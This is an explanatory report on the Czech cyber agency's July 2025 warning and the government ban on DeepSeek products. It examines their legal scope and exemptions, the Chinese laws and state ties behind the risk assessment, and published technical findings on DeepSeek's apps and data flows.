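# The Czech warning against DeepSeek and the government ban of July 2025

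## What did NÚKIB and the Czech government decide, and whom does it bind?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. It develops large language models, the software behind chatbots, and offers them through a mobile app, a website and an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software query DeepSeek's servers. It also publishes models that anyone with suitable computers can download and run without DeepSeek's involvement. The company became known worldwide in January 2025 with a model that, according to The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency*, seemed to rival American ones for far less money.

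On 9 July 2025 the Czech government barred DeepSeek's products from the state administration. Petr Fiala, then prime minister, announced the ban, which followed a recommendation from the National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB), according to Expats.cz's *Czech government bans China's DeepSeek AI, warns of security risks* (2025). NÚKIB is the central state authority for cyber security and supervises the operators of important computer systems. It published a formal warning against the same products on 10 July. The warning is dated 9 July but took effect on publication, so Czech documents cite it under either date.

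NÚKIB's warning and the government's measure bind different people, and only the government's measure is a ban. Press reports often merge the two into a single Czech ban.

### The warning

NÚKIB issued its *Warning* (2025) under section 12(1) of the Cyber Security Act then in force (no. 181/2014), under which the agency issues a warning when it learns of a cyber threat. It had issued such warnings against Chinese technology before. It warned against the telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE on 17 December 2018, according to its letter *Poskytnutí odkazu na zveřejněnou informaci* (2026). It warned against the video app TikTok on 8 March 2023, according to *Zadávací dokumentace* (2026), the tender documents of SPCSS, a state enterprise that runs data centres.

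NÚKIB based its warning against DeepSeek on Chinese law, the company's apparent ties to the Chinese state and weak security in its mobile app. The warning covers the apps, websites, online services and API of DeepSeek and its parent, subsidiary and affiliated companies. NÚKIB calls these the "affected products". The warning applies to their use on devices that can access critical information infrastructure, the information systems of essential services, or "important information systems", a Czech legal category of systems run by public authorities. NÚKIB's annual report, *Zpráva o stavu kybernetické bezpečnosti České republiky 2025* (2026), counts 134 critical infrastructure systems, 183 essential-service systems and 635 important information systems.

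The operators of these systems, or "obliged entities", already had to carry out regular risk analyses. They list the assets they need to protect, value them by the damage a breach would do, identify threats and vulnerabilities, and then determine the level of risk and the measures to reduce it. The warning sets the threat from DeepSeek's products at "High", which on the official scale means likely to very likely. An operator with its own scale must use the equivalent level. Operators still judge the rest themselves, including how much risk to accept, so two of them can take the same warning into account and adopt different rules.

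So the warning does not forbid anything by itself. NÚKIB's *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 3. září 2025* (2025), its guidance on a later warning of the same type, describes a duty to weigh the risk, not an unconditional ban. In practice the difference may be small, because few operators of a power grid or a hospital need DeepSeek's chatbot, and blocking it is the easiest response to a threat rated "High". NÚKIB's *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025), the guidance for obliged entities, recommends measures that include an internal rule prohibiting access and defining any exceptions.

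The duties of digital service providers come instead from an EU implementing regulation, and NÚKIB says these providers "should" consider the warning when they analyse risks and manage suppliers. The warning creates no security duties for people and organisations that have none under the Act.

NÚKIB recommends that members of the public check what access DeepSeek's products request and what data the products collect, and install only apps they trust. Its advice is stricter, though not entirely consistent, for people whose data might interest a foreign intelligence service, such as holders of high political or public office. In the warning, NÚKIB asks them to consider restricting or completely prohibiting their use of the products. In its announcement of the two measures, NÚKIB (2025) recommends that they not use them at all.

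The warning also affects purchasing, because obliged entities must take security requirements into account when they choose a supplier for a regulated system and must write those requirements into the contract. Procurement law forbids unjustified obstacles to competition, but NÚKIB says that a restriction based on a lawful warning is not unjustified. In its view, a public buyer may therefore exclude DeepSeek's technology in the tender conditions from the start. The Office for the Protection of Competition decides procurement disputes, but the Cyber Security Act supported NÚKIB's view to the extent that the requirements were necessary to meet duties under the Act.

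In tender documents from January 2026 for a network-management system worth an estimated 10.35 million crowns, SPCSS required bidders to declare that they complied with the warnings on TikTok and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek clause is badly drafted. Its double negative literally forbids suppliers *not* to use the products, and the declaration it demands refers to the TikTok warning. But the clause's heading refers to a ban on using DeepSeek products on devices, so SPCSS almost certainly meant to impose a flat prohibition on its suppliers, although the warning only created a duty to weigh the risk.

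### The government resolution

Government resolution no. 537 of 9 July 2025 is an outright ban. According to NÚKIB, it instructs members of the government, ministries and other central offices to ensure that the bodies under them do not use the affected products when performing their duties. It covers all state-owned devices. The government's rules of procedure allow 30 days for compliance, so the deadline was about 8 August 2025. The ban does not depend on a risk analysis, so an office cannot exempt itself by concluding that its own use is harmless.

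NÚKIB explains in its July guidance that the resolution has higher legal force than the warning, and that the warning's duties do not apply to the authorities the resolution covers. The agency issued a separate guidance paper for these authorities. It does not list regions and municipalities in its summary of who must obey the resolution. The warning presumably binds those that run an important information system.

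### What the exemptions cover

Both measures allow an exemption for published DeepSeek models that run on the user's own computers. The model must be open source, with its entire source code publicly available and open to analysis, and it must run locally "without the ability to communicate" with servers used by DeepSeek or its related companies. Under this wording, a machine that could reach those servers but does not would fail to qualify, so a careful operator will cut the connection and be able to prove that it is cut.

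The source-code condition is unclear for language models, which consist mainly of weights (the numbers that training produces) and contain little code. NÚKIB does not explain in the warning whether making the weights and the code needed to run them public is enough. It probably is, because an exemption that also required the training data and training code would cover almost no models.

The warning also exempts security testing, research and analysis of the affected products. This covers a laboratory that takes the app apart, but not a historian who uses the chatbot to summarise documents, because the product itself must be the subject of the research. NÚKIB mentions no such exemption in its summary of the resolution, so a ministry's security team should not assume that it may install the app on a state-owned phone for testing.

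### How the rules apply in practice

A ministry official who opens the DeepSeek app on an office phone breaches the ban, whatever they ask it. Neither measure applies if the same official uses a private phone at home for private purposes, although the recommendation to abstain covers those who are senior enough. It is unclear whether the ban covers work done on a private phone. The instruction not to use the products "in the execution of their duties" would cover it, but NÚKIB's next sentence ties the ban to state-owned devices. The warning would have covered private phones that connect to an important information system, because it applies to any device with that access, regardless of who owns it. However, NÚKIB has exempted ministries from the warning. The safer reading is that officials may not use the products for work on any device.

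An energy company that controls its network through critical information infrastructure has to rate the threat as "High" for every laptop and phone with access to that system, and then respond to it. The duty does not cover a marketing department computer without such access. Few companies separate their networks so neatly, however, and NÚKIB stresses in the warning that mobile devices are often part of regulated systems. It also recommends protecting the phones of strategically important staff even when those phones are not part of a regulated system, because an attacker could use information about such people for blackmail.

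A private firm outside the Act, such as an architect's office, may use DeepSeek as it likes. NÚKIB states in its guidance that the warning creates no duty for such firms, not even indirectly. A contract can still impose one. If the same firm had bid for the SPCSS tender, it would have had to sign the declaration.

A university that downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on its own server meets the exemption if the server cannot contact DeepSeek. Universities can set stricter rules, as Jan Evangelista Purkyně University in Ústí nad Labem (UJEP) did. A week after the warning, UJEP, which regards itself as bound by the Act, banned the products for staff, students and outside collaborators on all devices that use its systems or network. UJEP's *Stanovisko Univerzity Jana Evangelisty Purkyně v Ústí nad Labem k varování* (2025) exempts offline models only for security testing, research or analysis.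 A model on the university's server that answers students' administrative questions would therefore meet NÚKIB's exemption but break UJEP's rule. Other exceptions are temporary and require a written request with a risk analysis and approval from the university's cyber security manager. Charles University's less strict *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* (2025) passed NÚKIB's warning and its exemptions on to users on 11 July.

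Third-party software is harder to police. An office may buy a translation or search tool that forwards its text to DeepSeek's API. Both measures cover the API, but NÚKIB acknowledges in the warning that the connection may not be apparent to the user. Monitoring the office's own network will reveal the connection if the tool contacts DeepSeek directly, but not if the tool sends the text to its vendor's server, which then calls the API. In that case, the office has to rely on asking the vendor and writing the answer into the contract.

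NÚKIB has not settled whether the warning covers a DeepSeek model that a Western cloud company hosts on its own servers, which is a common arrangement. The affected products are those "provided by" DeepSeek or its related companies. On one reading, the cloud company provides the service and no data reach DeepSeek, so the warning does not apply. On the other, the model remains a DeepSeek product wherever it runs and is excluded only if it meets the exemption, which requires local deployment. A remote data centre is not local in any usual sense. The exemption supports the stricter reading, because it would be unnecessary if downloaded models were never affected products. The warning's purpose supports the looser one, since it mainly addresses data flowing to China and flaws in the app. The July guidance does not resolve the question, and the same doubt applies to a model that an organisation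 installs on a rented server. An obliged entity can justify either answer in its risk analysis. A ministry does not have that flexibility and would be wise to ask NÚKIB first.

### Implementation and present status

NÚKIB's July guidance lists technical steps for finding, removing and blocking DeepSeek. To find existing use, NÚKIB suggests asking employees to report it, searching network traffic and domain-name queries for DeepSeek's addresses, and auditing logs of visited websites and downloaded software. Organisations can then remove the app remotely with the tools they use to manage computers and phones. To prevent its return, they can block DeepSeek's domains and IP addresses, withdraw employees' rights to install software, or allow only approved applications to run. These methods are standard, and an organisation that already manages its devices centrally could apply most of them quickly.

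NÚKIB issued a broader warning on 3 September 2025. *Varování* (2025) concerns any transfer of system and user data to China, including Hong Kong and Macao, or to entities based there, as well as the remote administration of technical equipment from those places. The agency again rated the threat "High", and obliged entities must again take it into account. This warning would cover DeepSeek's online services even without the one from July, and it would also cover rival Chinese chatbots that no warning has yet named. It would not cover a DeepSeek model that a Western company runs entirely outside China, unless someone in China administers the equipment or receives the data.

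On 1 November 2025, a new Cyber Security Act, no. 264/2025, replaced the Act under which both warnings were issued. Section 71(3), in Sbírka zákonů's *Akt č. 264/2025 Sb* (2025), provides that warnings issued under the old Act count as warnings under the new one. The DeepSeek warning therefore still applies in December 2026 unless it has been withdrawn, and there is no sign that it has.

The new Act has changed who must heed the warning, though. It divides providers of regulated services into a higher-duty regime and a lower-duty one. According to NÚKIB's September guidance, providers with higher duties must include warnings in their risk management, and those not previously regulated have a year to do so. For providers with lower duties this is mostly voluntary, except where a warning affects the security requirements they must put into supplier contracts. NÚKIB wrote this guidance while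 the implementing decrees were still drafts. The decree for the higher regime, NÚKIB's *Vyhláška o bezpečnostních opatřeních poskytovatele regulované služby v režimu vyšších povinností* (2025), followed on 26 September. NÚKIB expects the new Act to impose duties on more than 6,000 entities, so the warning may reach many organisations that it did not bind in July 2025, while some that it did bind may now treat it as advice.

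The new Act also includes a stronger instrument, a screening mechanism that the state could use to restrict risky suppliers in the most critical services. The mechanism is not yet in operation. In its report on 2025, NÚKIB explains that two government regulations needed to determine who is subject to it were delayed in consultations between ministries.

The resolution's current status is less certain than the warning's. Andrej Babiš's government, in office since December 2025, decided in November 2026 to set up a government council for artificial intelligence, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* (2026), but no repeal or reaffirmation of resolution 537 has come to light. Government resolutions do not ordinarily lapse when the cabinet changes, so the ban is probably still in force.

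No figures have emerged on how many offices or companies comply with either measure. NÚKIB carried out 22 inspections and audits under the old Act in 2025, among several hundred operators, and did not single out DeepSeek in its account of them. The main shortcomings it found included unsystematic risk analysis and serious weaknesses in supplier management, the two processes the warning depends on for its effect.

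## Why did NÚKIB think the Chinese state could obtain the data?

DeepSeek keeps its users' data on servers in China, which NÚKIB considers dangerous because Chinese law obliges companies there to help the security services and keep their secrets. NÚKIB adds that the state can influence private firms through shareholdings and through Communist Party units inside them, and that DeepSeek appears to be close to the government. It also notes that China has already spied on the Czech Republic. NÚKIB concludes that China is "highly likely" to use the capabilities of DeepSeek's products for intelligence activities.

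This is a forecast. NÚKIB does not claim that DeepSeek has given any Czech user's data to Chinese intelligence, and it cites no public case. It relied partly on classified information from Czech and foreign partners, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence. It could issue the warning without a proven case because the Act only required it to have learned of a threat. The wording is also ambiguous, since using the products' "capabilities" could mean reading what Czech users type, but could equally mean a Chinese agency running DeepSeek's models for its own analysis, which no Czech measure could prevent.

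NÚKIB looks at the law of a supplier's home country because it does not think inspection is enough. It explained in its September 2025 warning on data transfers to China that most states, including the Czech Republic, lack the capacity to check complex products regularly, especially when the manufacturer can change them remotely. An update can change a product after it has passed inspection. Users therefore have to decide whether they trust the manufacturer and the state it answers to.

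### The five Chinese laws

The National Security Law of 2015 places a general duty on all Chinese citizens and organisations to help the authorities with state security. WireScreen, a business intelligence vendor, describes it as a framework law with few specific permissions, procedures or penalties. On its own, it would be a weak legal basis for demanding a company's chat logs.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is more specific. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence efforts "in accordance with law", and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn of. NÚKIB's paraphrase omits the words "in accordance with law", which are central to much of the scholarly dispute. It also leaves out two articles that would have helped its case. Article 14 lets intelligence institutions request "necessary support, assistance, and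 cooperation", and Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted premises, question people and read or collect relevant files, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*.

NÚKIB cites the 2014 version of the Counter-Espionage Law. That version requires Chinese companies to cooperate with the authorities and supply information about foreign clients suspected of espionage, and no independent court reviews what counts as espionage. China revised the law in April 2023, more than two years before the warning. According to a US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) bulletin for American companies, the revision widened the definition of espionage from obtaining state secrets or intelligence to obtaining any document, data or object connected with national security. NÚKIB did not mention the change until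 September. The change strengthens its argument, because the authorities can treat more foreign customers as suspects and request information about them.

The Company Law reference is out of date too. NÚKIB cites Article 19 of the 2013 version, under which a company must have a Communist Party organisation and provide the conditions for its activities. China revised the law in December 2023, effective July 2024, and the same rule is now in Article 18. The Party's constitution calls for such a unit where a workplace has at least three party members, which a firm of DeepSeek's size almost certainly has. The article gives the unit no right to the company's data and no seat on its board. NÚKIB adds that, according to its partners' findings, the Party influences decisions such as staff appointments, but it says this of Chinese companies in general.

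Under China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities, a manufacturer that discovers a security flaw in its product must report it within two days to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which according to NÚKIB passes it on to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. NÚKIB describes a flat ban on telling foreigners about the flaw, but according to NCSC (2023) the ban lasts only until the Chinese authorities have completed an assessment. Either way, Chinese intelligence could learn of a flaw in the DeepSeek app before its users do, and could use it to break into their phones without asking the company for anything.

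None of these laws is specific to DeepSeek, and some also apply to non-Chinese firms. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, finds that the intelligence law covers every organisation on Chinese territory, including the local operations of foreign companies but not their parent companies abroad. According to the brief, the law reaches further in groups with a Chinese parent, because nothing in it prevents the parent from instructing its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate. The telecommunications company Huawei submitted a legal opinion in 2018 that denied this. If Carlsson is right, DeepSeek could not avoid the problem simply by opening a European subsidiary with servers in Europe.

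### Can a company refuse?

Legal writers disagree about how much Article 7 demands. Murray Scot Tanner, an American defence analyst, read it broadly within weeks of the law's adoption. In *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) argued that the law shifted citizens' duties from helping to stop foreign spies to helping China's own. He relied on Articles 2 to 4, which in his account describe intelligence work as collecting open or secret information, at home or abroad, to protect almost any national interest, including economic prosperity. A columnist in The Cipher Brief goes further and claims that the law was meant to make clear to Chinese people that they had no choice but to become intelligence collectors, though this is hard to find in a text about supporting intelligence work.

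Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University replied in the Financial Times that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work under the law must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, also doubted that the article was intended to require people to gather or share information. He thought Article 11 was the best guide to what intelligence work means. That article covers conduct that endangers China's security or interests, if foreign groups carry it out, direct it or collude in it. Daum noted that cooperation has to be "in accordance with law", which may include China's law on personal information. He added that the intelligence law punishes obstruction but has no mechanism for enforcing Article 7 itself.

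The narrow reading would protect Czech users less than it might seem, because Chinese authorities interpret threats to national security very widely. Carlsson notes that rules issued in 2017 treat spreading "distorted" facts that may harm state security as a spying-related offence, and that official spokespeople have called foreign descriptions of China's human rights record distorted. A Czech diplomat drafting a paper on that subject could therefore be of interest even under Daum's definition.

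The penalties are also disputed. In an essay republished by the Washington International Trade Association, Tanner observes that the authorities may detain or prosecute people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but that the law does not distinguish obstruction from failing to help. A manager who refuses a request therefore cannot know in advance whether the authorities will treat the refusal as obstruction.

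In practice, the two camps largely agree. In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, Daum accepted that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. Carlsson reaches the same view from the opposite direction, arguing that the law confirmed an existing practice and that companies find it hard to refuse because of custom and the party-state's power, not because of any statute. NÚKIB is therefore probably right that DeepSeek could not reliably refuse, but it puts too much weight on the statutes, since the risk would be much the same if China repealed Article 7.

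The United States also claims legal powers to obtain foreigners' data, as defenders of Chinese companies often point out. The CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges American providers that receive a valid order to produce data under their control, even if they store it abroad. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the data-transfer arrangement then in force with the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. But American providers can challenge an order before an independent court, and some have done so. By contrast, a 2021 Catholic University of Leuven study for the European Data Protection Board, cited in NÚKIB's September warning, found that Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to data without sufficient independent oversight. The Czech Republic is also an ally of the United States, and a security agency can reasonably make the political judgement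 that the same legal power is less threatening in American hands.

### DeepSeek's own ties to the state

If the legal argument applies to every technology company in China, the case against DeepSeek in particular has to come from its own connections and its app. Most of the connections NÚKIB lists are weak evidence.

The first reason is that Liang Wenfeng, who founded both DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, attended a symposium that Premier Li Qiang hosted in January 2025 to hear comments on the government's annual work report. The other guests included academics and people from culture and sport. The invitation shows that the government had noticed DeepSeek and wanted to be seen with it, but not that Liang takes instructions from the government.

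NÚKIB also notes that High-Flyer received the status of a national high-tech enterprise in 2020 and 2023. The certificate lasts three years and lowers a company's corporate tax rate, so the second date looks like a renewal. Several hundred thousand Chinese companies hold one. The location of the offices is also weak evidence. NÚKIB points out that the state manages and subsidises Hangzhou's technology corridor, but many private companies work in the city, including the online retailer Alibaba. NÚKIB also claims that nobody can manage a hedge fund in China without the Party's approval and control, but it gives no source, which weakens the claim. Chinese fund managers do have to register with an industry association under the state securities regulator, but this requirement is much weaker than Party control of their decisions.

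The claim about military research is more serious but also more tentative. NÚKIB says Liang was "probably" involved in research on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, through his university professor, "Xiang Qiyu". The professor has published studies and holds patents on, among other things, autonomous vehicles in battlespaces with unpredictable terrain. Chinese profiles of Liang name his supervisor at Zhejiang University as Xiang Zhiyu, a specialist in computer vision, so NÚKIB has probably got the name wrong. NÚKIB does not identify any paper or patent that Liang himself worked on. Even if he did contribute as a student, he did so more than a decade before DeepSeek existed, and his involvement has little bearing on who can read the data on the company's servers.

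NÚKIB treats censorship as further proof of state control, since the chatbot refuses to discuss the events on Tiananmen Square and repeats the Communist Party's line on Taiwan. Anyone can test this, so it is the best-documented sign that DeepSeek does what the state requires. But China imposes content rules on all chatbots it allows the public to use. Following published content rules is also different from secretly handing over foreigners' data, although a company that cannot refuse to censor its chatbot is unlikely to refuse a demand for data.

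The evidence on ownership has become stronger since the warning. NÚKIB described how the state can steer private firms through small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares, but did not say that anyone held such a share in DeepSeek. The company first took outside money in 2026, in a round worth over $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang himself put in a controlling share and that the main backers were the technology group Tencent and the battery maker CATL. A further round of nearly $16 billion followed, and this time the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that company records list the state-owned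 operators China Mobile and China Telecom as investors in the partnership DeepSeek used for its second round. No golden share is publicly known, and a minority investor does not normally see customers' data. But NÚKIB could now cite state investment in DeepSeek itself, whereas in July 2025 it had to rely on arguments about Chinese companies in general.

### APT31 and the Czech foreign ministry

China's interest in Czech secrets is the best-supported step of the argument. NÚKIB reports that the hacking group APT31, which it links to China's Ministry of State Security, has been attacking an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. NÚKIB, Military Intelligence, the foreign intelligence service and the Security Information Service, which handles domestic counter-intelligence, all analysed the campaign. They agreed that China and APT31 were responsible, and the government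 said so publicly in 2025. NÚKIB does not set out the technical evidence in the warning, so readers have to trust the agencies, but other governments have accused the same group. NÚKIB mentions Belgium, which in 2022 named APT31 among the groups behind an attack on its interior ministry, and the United Kingdom, which in 2024 blamed it for targeting members of Parliament.

The attribution is good evidence of motive but not of method, because APT31 broke into a network from outside and no Chinese company handed anything over. A state with capable hackers arguably has less need of a chatbot company, although the two methods can support each other. The Security Information Service found that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Chinese phishing attacks on Czech institutions became more sophisticated while the number of targets fell, and that some attacks were aimed at particular people. A record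 of an official's chatbot questions would help anyone writing a phishing message to that official.

### Has China used its power over DeepSeek?

The Chinese state's legal power to demand data does not prove that it has used that power, and there is no public case involving Czech data. The lack of a public case is weak evidence either way, because Chinese law would require DeepSeek to keep such a request secret. That secrecy would also make it very hard to show that NÚKIB was wrong.

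The most direct accusation came from an unnamed senior US State Department official, who told Reuters in June 2025, about two weeks before the Czech warning, that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. If true, what NÚKIB forecast was already happening, but the official did not identify a specific transfer of data. A year later, American officials came close to putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist over its alleged help to the Chinese armed forces and spy agencies. The White House stopped short because it did not want to strain relations with Beijing, according to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. The episode suggests that some officials found the evidence persuasive, but it did not make that evidence public.

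When the Department of Homeland Security published its reasons, in the order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, it was more cautious than the official had been. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the department as calling DeepSeek "privately-owned" and saying that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to China. The department's footnotes cite public material such as DeepSeek's privacy policy and a congressional committee's report, though it had also reviewed evidence from a federal council on procurement security. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to other Chinese models and to American ones. In its public case in 2026, the department therefore relied on much the same points as NÚKIB had in 2025, namely that Chinese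 law permits access, the servers are in China, and harm is possible.

In a separate allegation in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Bot Mutiny. Beijing has dismissed such claims. The accusation is about copying models, not access to users' conversations.

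In February 2025, after several governments had restricted DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This does not rule out demands under the National Intelligence Law, which would be legal in China. The ministry's protest at the American order in October 2026 concerned the overstretching of national security and did not address access to data. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) attributes that protest to DeepSeek in its headline, but the company had not responded to a request for comment. DeepSeek's privacy policy, like most, allows it to share information with public authorities where the law requires, but gives no indication of how often the Chinese authorities have asked.

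## What did the technical analysis find, and does running a model locally remove the risk?

The data that Chinese authorities could obtain depends on what DeepSeek collects and where it sends it. NÚKIB drew on its own tests, analyses by unnamed partners and published research, and examined the mobile app most closely. It lists many faults in the app, but the main risk is that the service, in normal use, sends everything a user types to servers in China.

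### What the app collects

DeepSeek's chatbot runs on the company's computers, not on the phone. When an official asks it to shorten a memo, the app sends the memo to DeepSeek, where the model writes an answer for the app to display. The app also sends any uploaded files. NÚKIB writes cautiously that the app "almost certainly" collects all the content users provide, but the service cannot work without doing so.

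The app also collects the phone's region, time zone, language, connection type, operating system, device model, processor and device name. On many iPhones the device name contains the owner's name by default. NowSecure (2025), an American mobile security company, ran the iOS app on real devices and reported on 6 February that the app processed the device name along with other tracking data.

Most of these details reveal little on their own, but combining them can identify one phone among millions, a technique known as fingerprinting. Data brokers sell information that can then link the phone to a person. In NowSecure's example, two people ask the chatbot the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student writing a paper, while the other uses the latest iPad on FirstNet, the network for American emergency services, and is therefore of interest to a foreign intelligence service.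 NowSecure admits that the example is contrived and that many apps collect similar data.

DeepSeek's privacy policy of December 2024 also listed keystroke patterns and rhythms, which can help identify a person. The company removed them from the policy in February 2025. It told South Korea's data protection regulator that it had never collected such data and had listed it before deciding what the service would gather, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Peek at DeepSeek*, a study of the Android app, lists keystroke patterns among the data collected, but it apparently relies on the older policy rather than its own tests. So there is no good public evidence that DeepSeek ever recorded them.

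NÚKIB also complains that DeepSeek does not specify how long it keeps data or whether it ever deletes it. This is only partly right, because in its policy of 14 February 2025, DeepSeek (2025) committed to keep what users type for as long as they have an account, and to delete or anonymise data it no longer needs. But it set no fixed limit, and it reserved the right to keep data for business interests such as improving the service.

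### Where the data goes

Storage in China is beyond dispute, because DeepSeek states it in its own policy. The evidence for the other destinations varies a great deal.

The best-supported link is to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. NowSecure recorded the iOS app sending device data to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform. SecurityScorecard found that the Android app contains ByteDance software that monitors performance and errors and can change settings remotely. The South Korean regulator established that DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcengine's operator. DeepSeek did not deny this and said it used the platform to improve security and the user interface. NÚKIB says its internal analysis also confirms the link.

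"Shared with ByteDance" may still suggest more than these findings show. Renting cloud services from a large technology company is ordinary, and the regulator called the cloud operator an affiliate of ByteDance but a separate legal entity, according to Asia Business Outlook's *South Korea Accuses DeepSeek of Transferring User Data*. The regulator objected that DeepSeek had no need to send the prompts to the operator and had not asked users for consent.

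The claim about the state-owned operator China Mobile is weaker. Tau (2025) reported in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* that the Canadian company Feroot Security had found links to China Mobile's identity-checking systems in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. Two academics, Joel Reardon in Calgary and Serge Egelman in Berkeley, confirmed the links. But nobody saw data reach China Mobile during test logins in North America, and nobody in that investigation tested the mobile app. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. One innocent possibility is that it serves people who register with a Chinese phone number.

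NÚKIB cites only "available information" for its claim about Huawei. In its guidance for obliged entities, the agency refers to data storage on Huawei and China Mobile servers, but in the warning it refers to transfers to them. It may have solid evidence, since it says its own analysis confirms "this information", but it is unclear whether that phrase covers the Huawei claim or only the ByteDance claim in the preceding sentence.

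Russia is the least certain destination for the data. According to one unnamed partner of NÚKIB, the app sends data to servers there that Zhejiang Taobao Network manages. NÚKIB does not say what kind of data or how much. In its guidance for obliged entities, it repeats that the app sends data to these servers, but in its separate guidance for ministries it refers to data being stored there, a stronger claim that the warning does not support. Taobao belongs to Alibaba, which also runs a large cloud business, so the servers could just be relays that DeepSeek rents.

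Tracing an internet address to a country is not always reliable. SecurityScorecard traced several ByteDance addresses, including apmplus.volces.com, to networks of the Chinese state operators China Telecom and China Unicom, but NowSecure traced apmplus.volces.com to an American network. Companies often answer requests from the server nearest the user, and a server in the United States can still pass data on to China.

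### Flaws in the apps

App Transport Security, a protection on Apple's phones, stops apps from sending unencrypted data. DeepSeek switched it off for its whole iOS app, so anyone able to watch the network, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi hotspot, could read some of the data and possibly alter it. NowSecure's examples were registration and device details that the app sent to Shumei, a Chinese fraud-detection company. The chat addresses on NowSecure's list use encrypted connections, so these findings don't demonstrate the exposure of prompts that NowSecure also warned about.

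The iOS app also uses 3DES, a cipher from the 1990s that security specialists now consider too weak. The key is written into the code and is the same in every copy, so anyone who takes the app apart can find it. NowSecure also found that the app left out the initialisation vector, a value that should change each time so that identical messages look different once encrypted. The encryption is poorly done, but in the case NowSecure traced, it protected a user ID inside a tracking component, not conversations. NÚKIB describes the weakness in general terms, so a reader could easily conclude that 3DES protects the chats.

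NowSecure also recovered usernames and passwords from temporary files on the phone, though an attacker would normally need physical access to the unlocked device to read them. Nearly all of NÚKIB's iOS findings match NowSecure's, including the one about device names. NÚKIB credits unnamed partners, so the two accounts may not be independent.

NÚKIB reports that the Android app does not check certificates, the digital documents by which a server proves its identity. Without that check, an attacker on the same network could pose as DeepSeek and collect login details. However, SecurityScorecard says it had to bypass a strict form of certificate check before it could read the app's traffic, which suggests that at least some connections did verify the server. SecurityScorecard tested version 1.0.8 on a simulated phone, apparently before mid-February 2025. NÚKIB gives no version or test date, so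 the two may have examined different releases.

NÚKIB names three further Android weaknesses. StrandHogg lets a malicious app show a fake login screen in place of the real one. Janus lets someone add malware to an app's installation file without breaking its digital signature. Tapjacking hides one button behind another, so the user grants a permission by mistake. All three work only if the user has installed something malicious, and newer versions of Android largely protect against the first two. NÚKIB also criticises the app for failing to detect when someone has removed a phone's built-in restrictions. This means the app keeps working on a phone that is already unsafe. It does not give an attacker control of the phone, although NÚKIB comes close to implying that in its warning.

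SecurityScorecard found that the Android app also used weak encryption and had keys in its code, and rated several flaws as high risk. The code samples in its report look more like textbook illustrations than extracts from the app, so its ratings are hard to check. It also found that the app shuts down when it detects analysis tools, which it considered odd for a company that claims to be transparent, though banking apps and games often do the same. It found no overtly malicious behaviour and concluded that the app stayed within its permissions. Like NowSecure, SecurityScorecard sells security services and has a commercial reason to sound alarmed, which makes these findings in DeepSeek's favour more credible.

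### The exposed database

The worst proven failure was on DeepSeek's servers, not in its apps. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked for DeepSeek systems reachable from the internet and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including chat histories in plain text and secret keys for the company's systems. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. Wiz only listed what it contained and alerted DeepSeek, which promptly closed access to it. It is unknown whether anyone else had found it first.

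Any careless developer might have left that database open, switched off Apple's protection or written a key into the code. Young companies regularly make such mistakes, and a competent team could fix most of them within weeks. But DeepSeek also stores data in China, uses conversations for training and relies on Chinese suppliers for analytics. These practices are part of how it runs its business, and no security update will remove them. The flaws alone would only justify NÚKIB telling people to wait for a better version.

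### What DeepSeek has changed

DeepSeek has fixed some of the problems that outsiders could verify or a regulator could make it fix. It closed the database, let users refuse to have their prompts used for training, and told the South Korean regulator that it had stopped sending prompts to ByteDance's cloud platform. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules in app rollout* gives the date it stopped as 10 April 2025, while The Asia Business Daily gives 10 March. NÚKIB does not mention the end of the transfers in its July warning.

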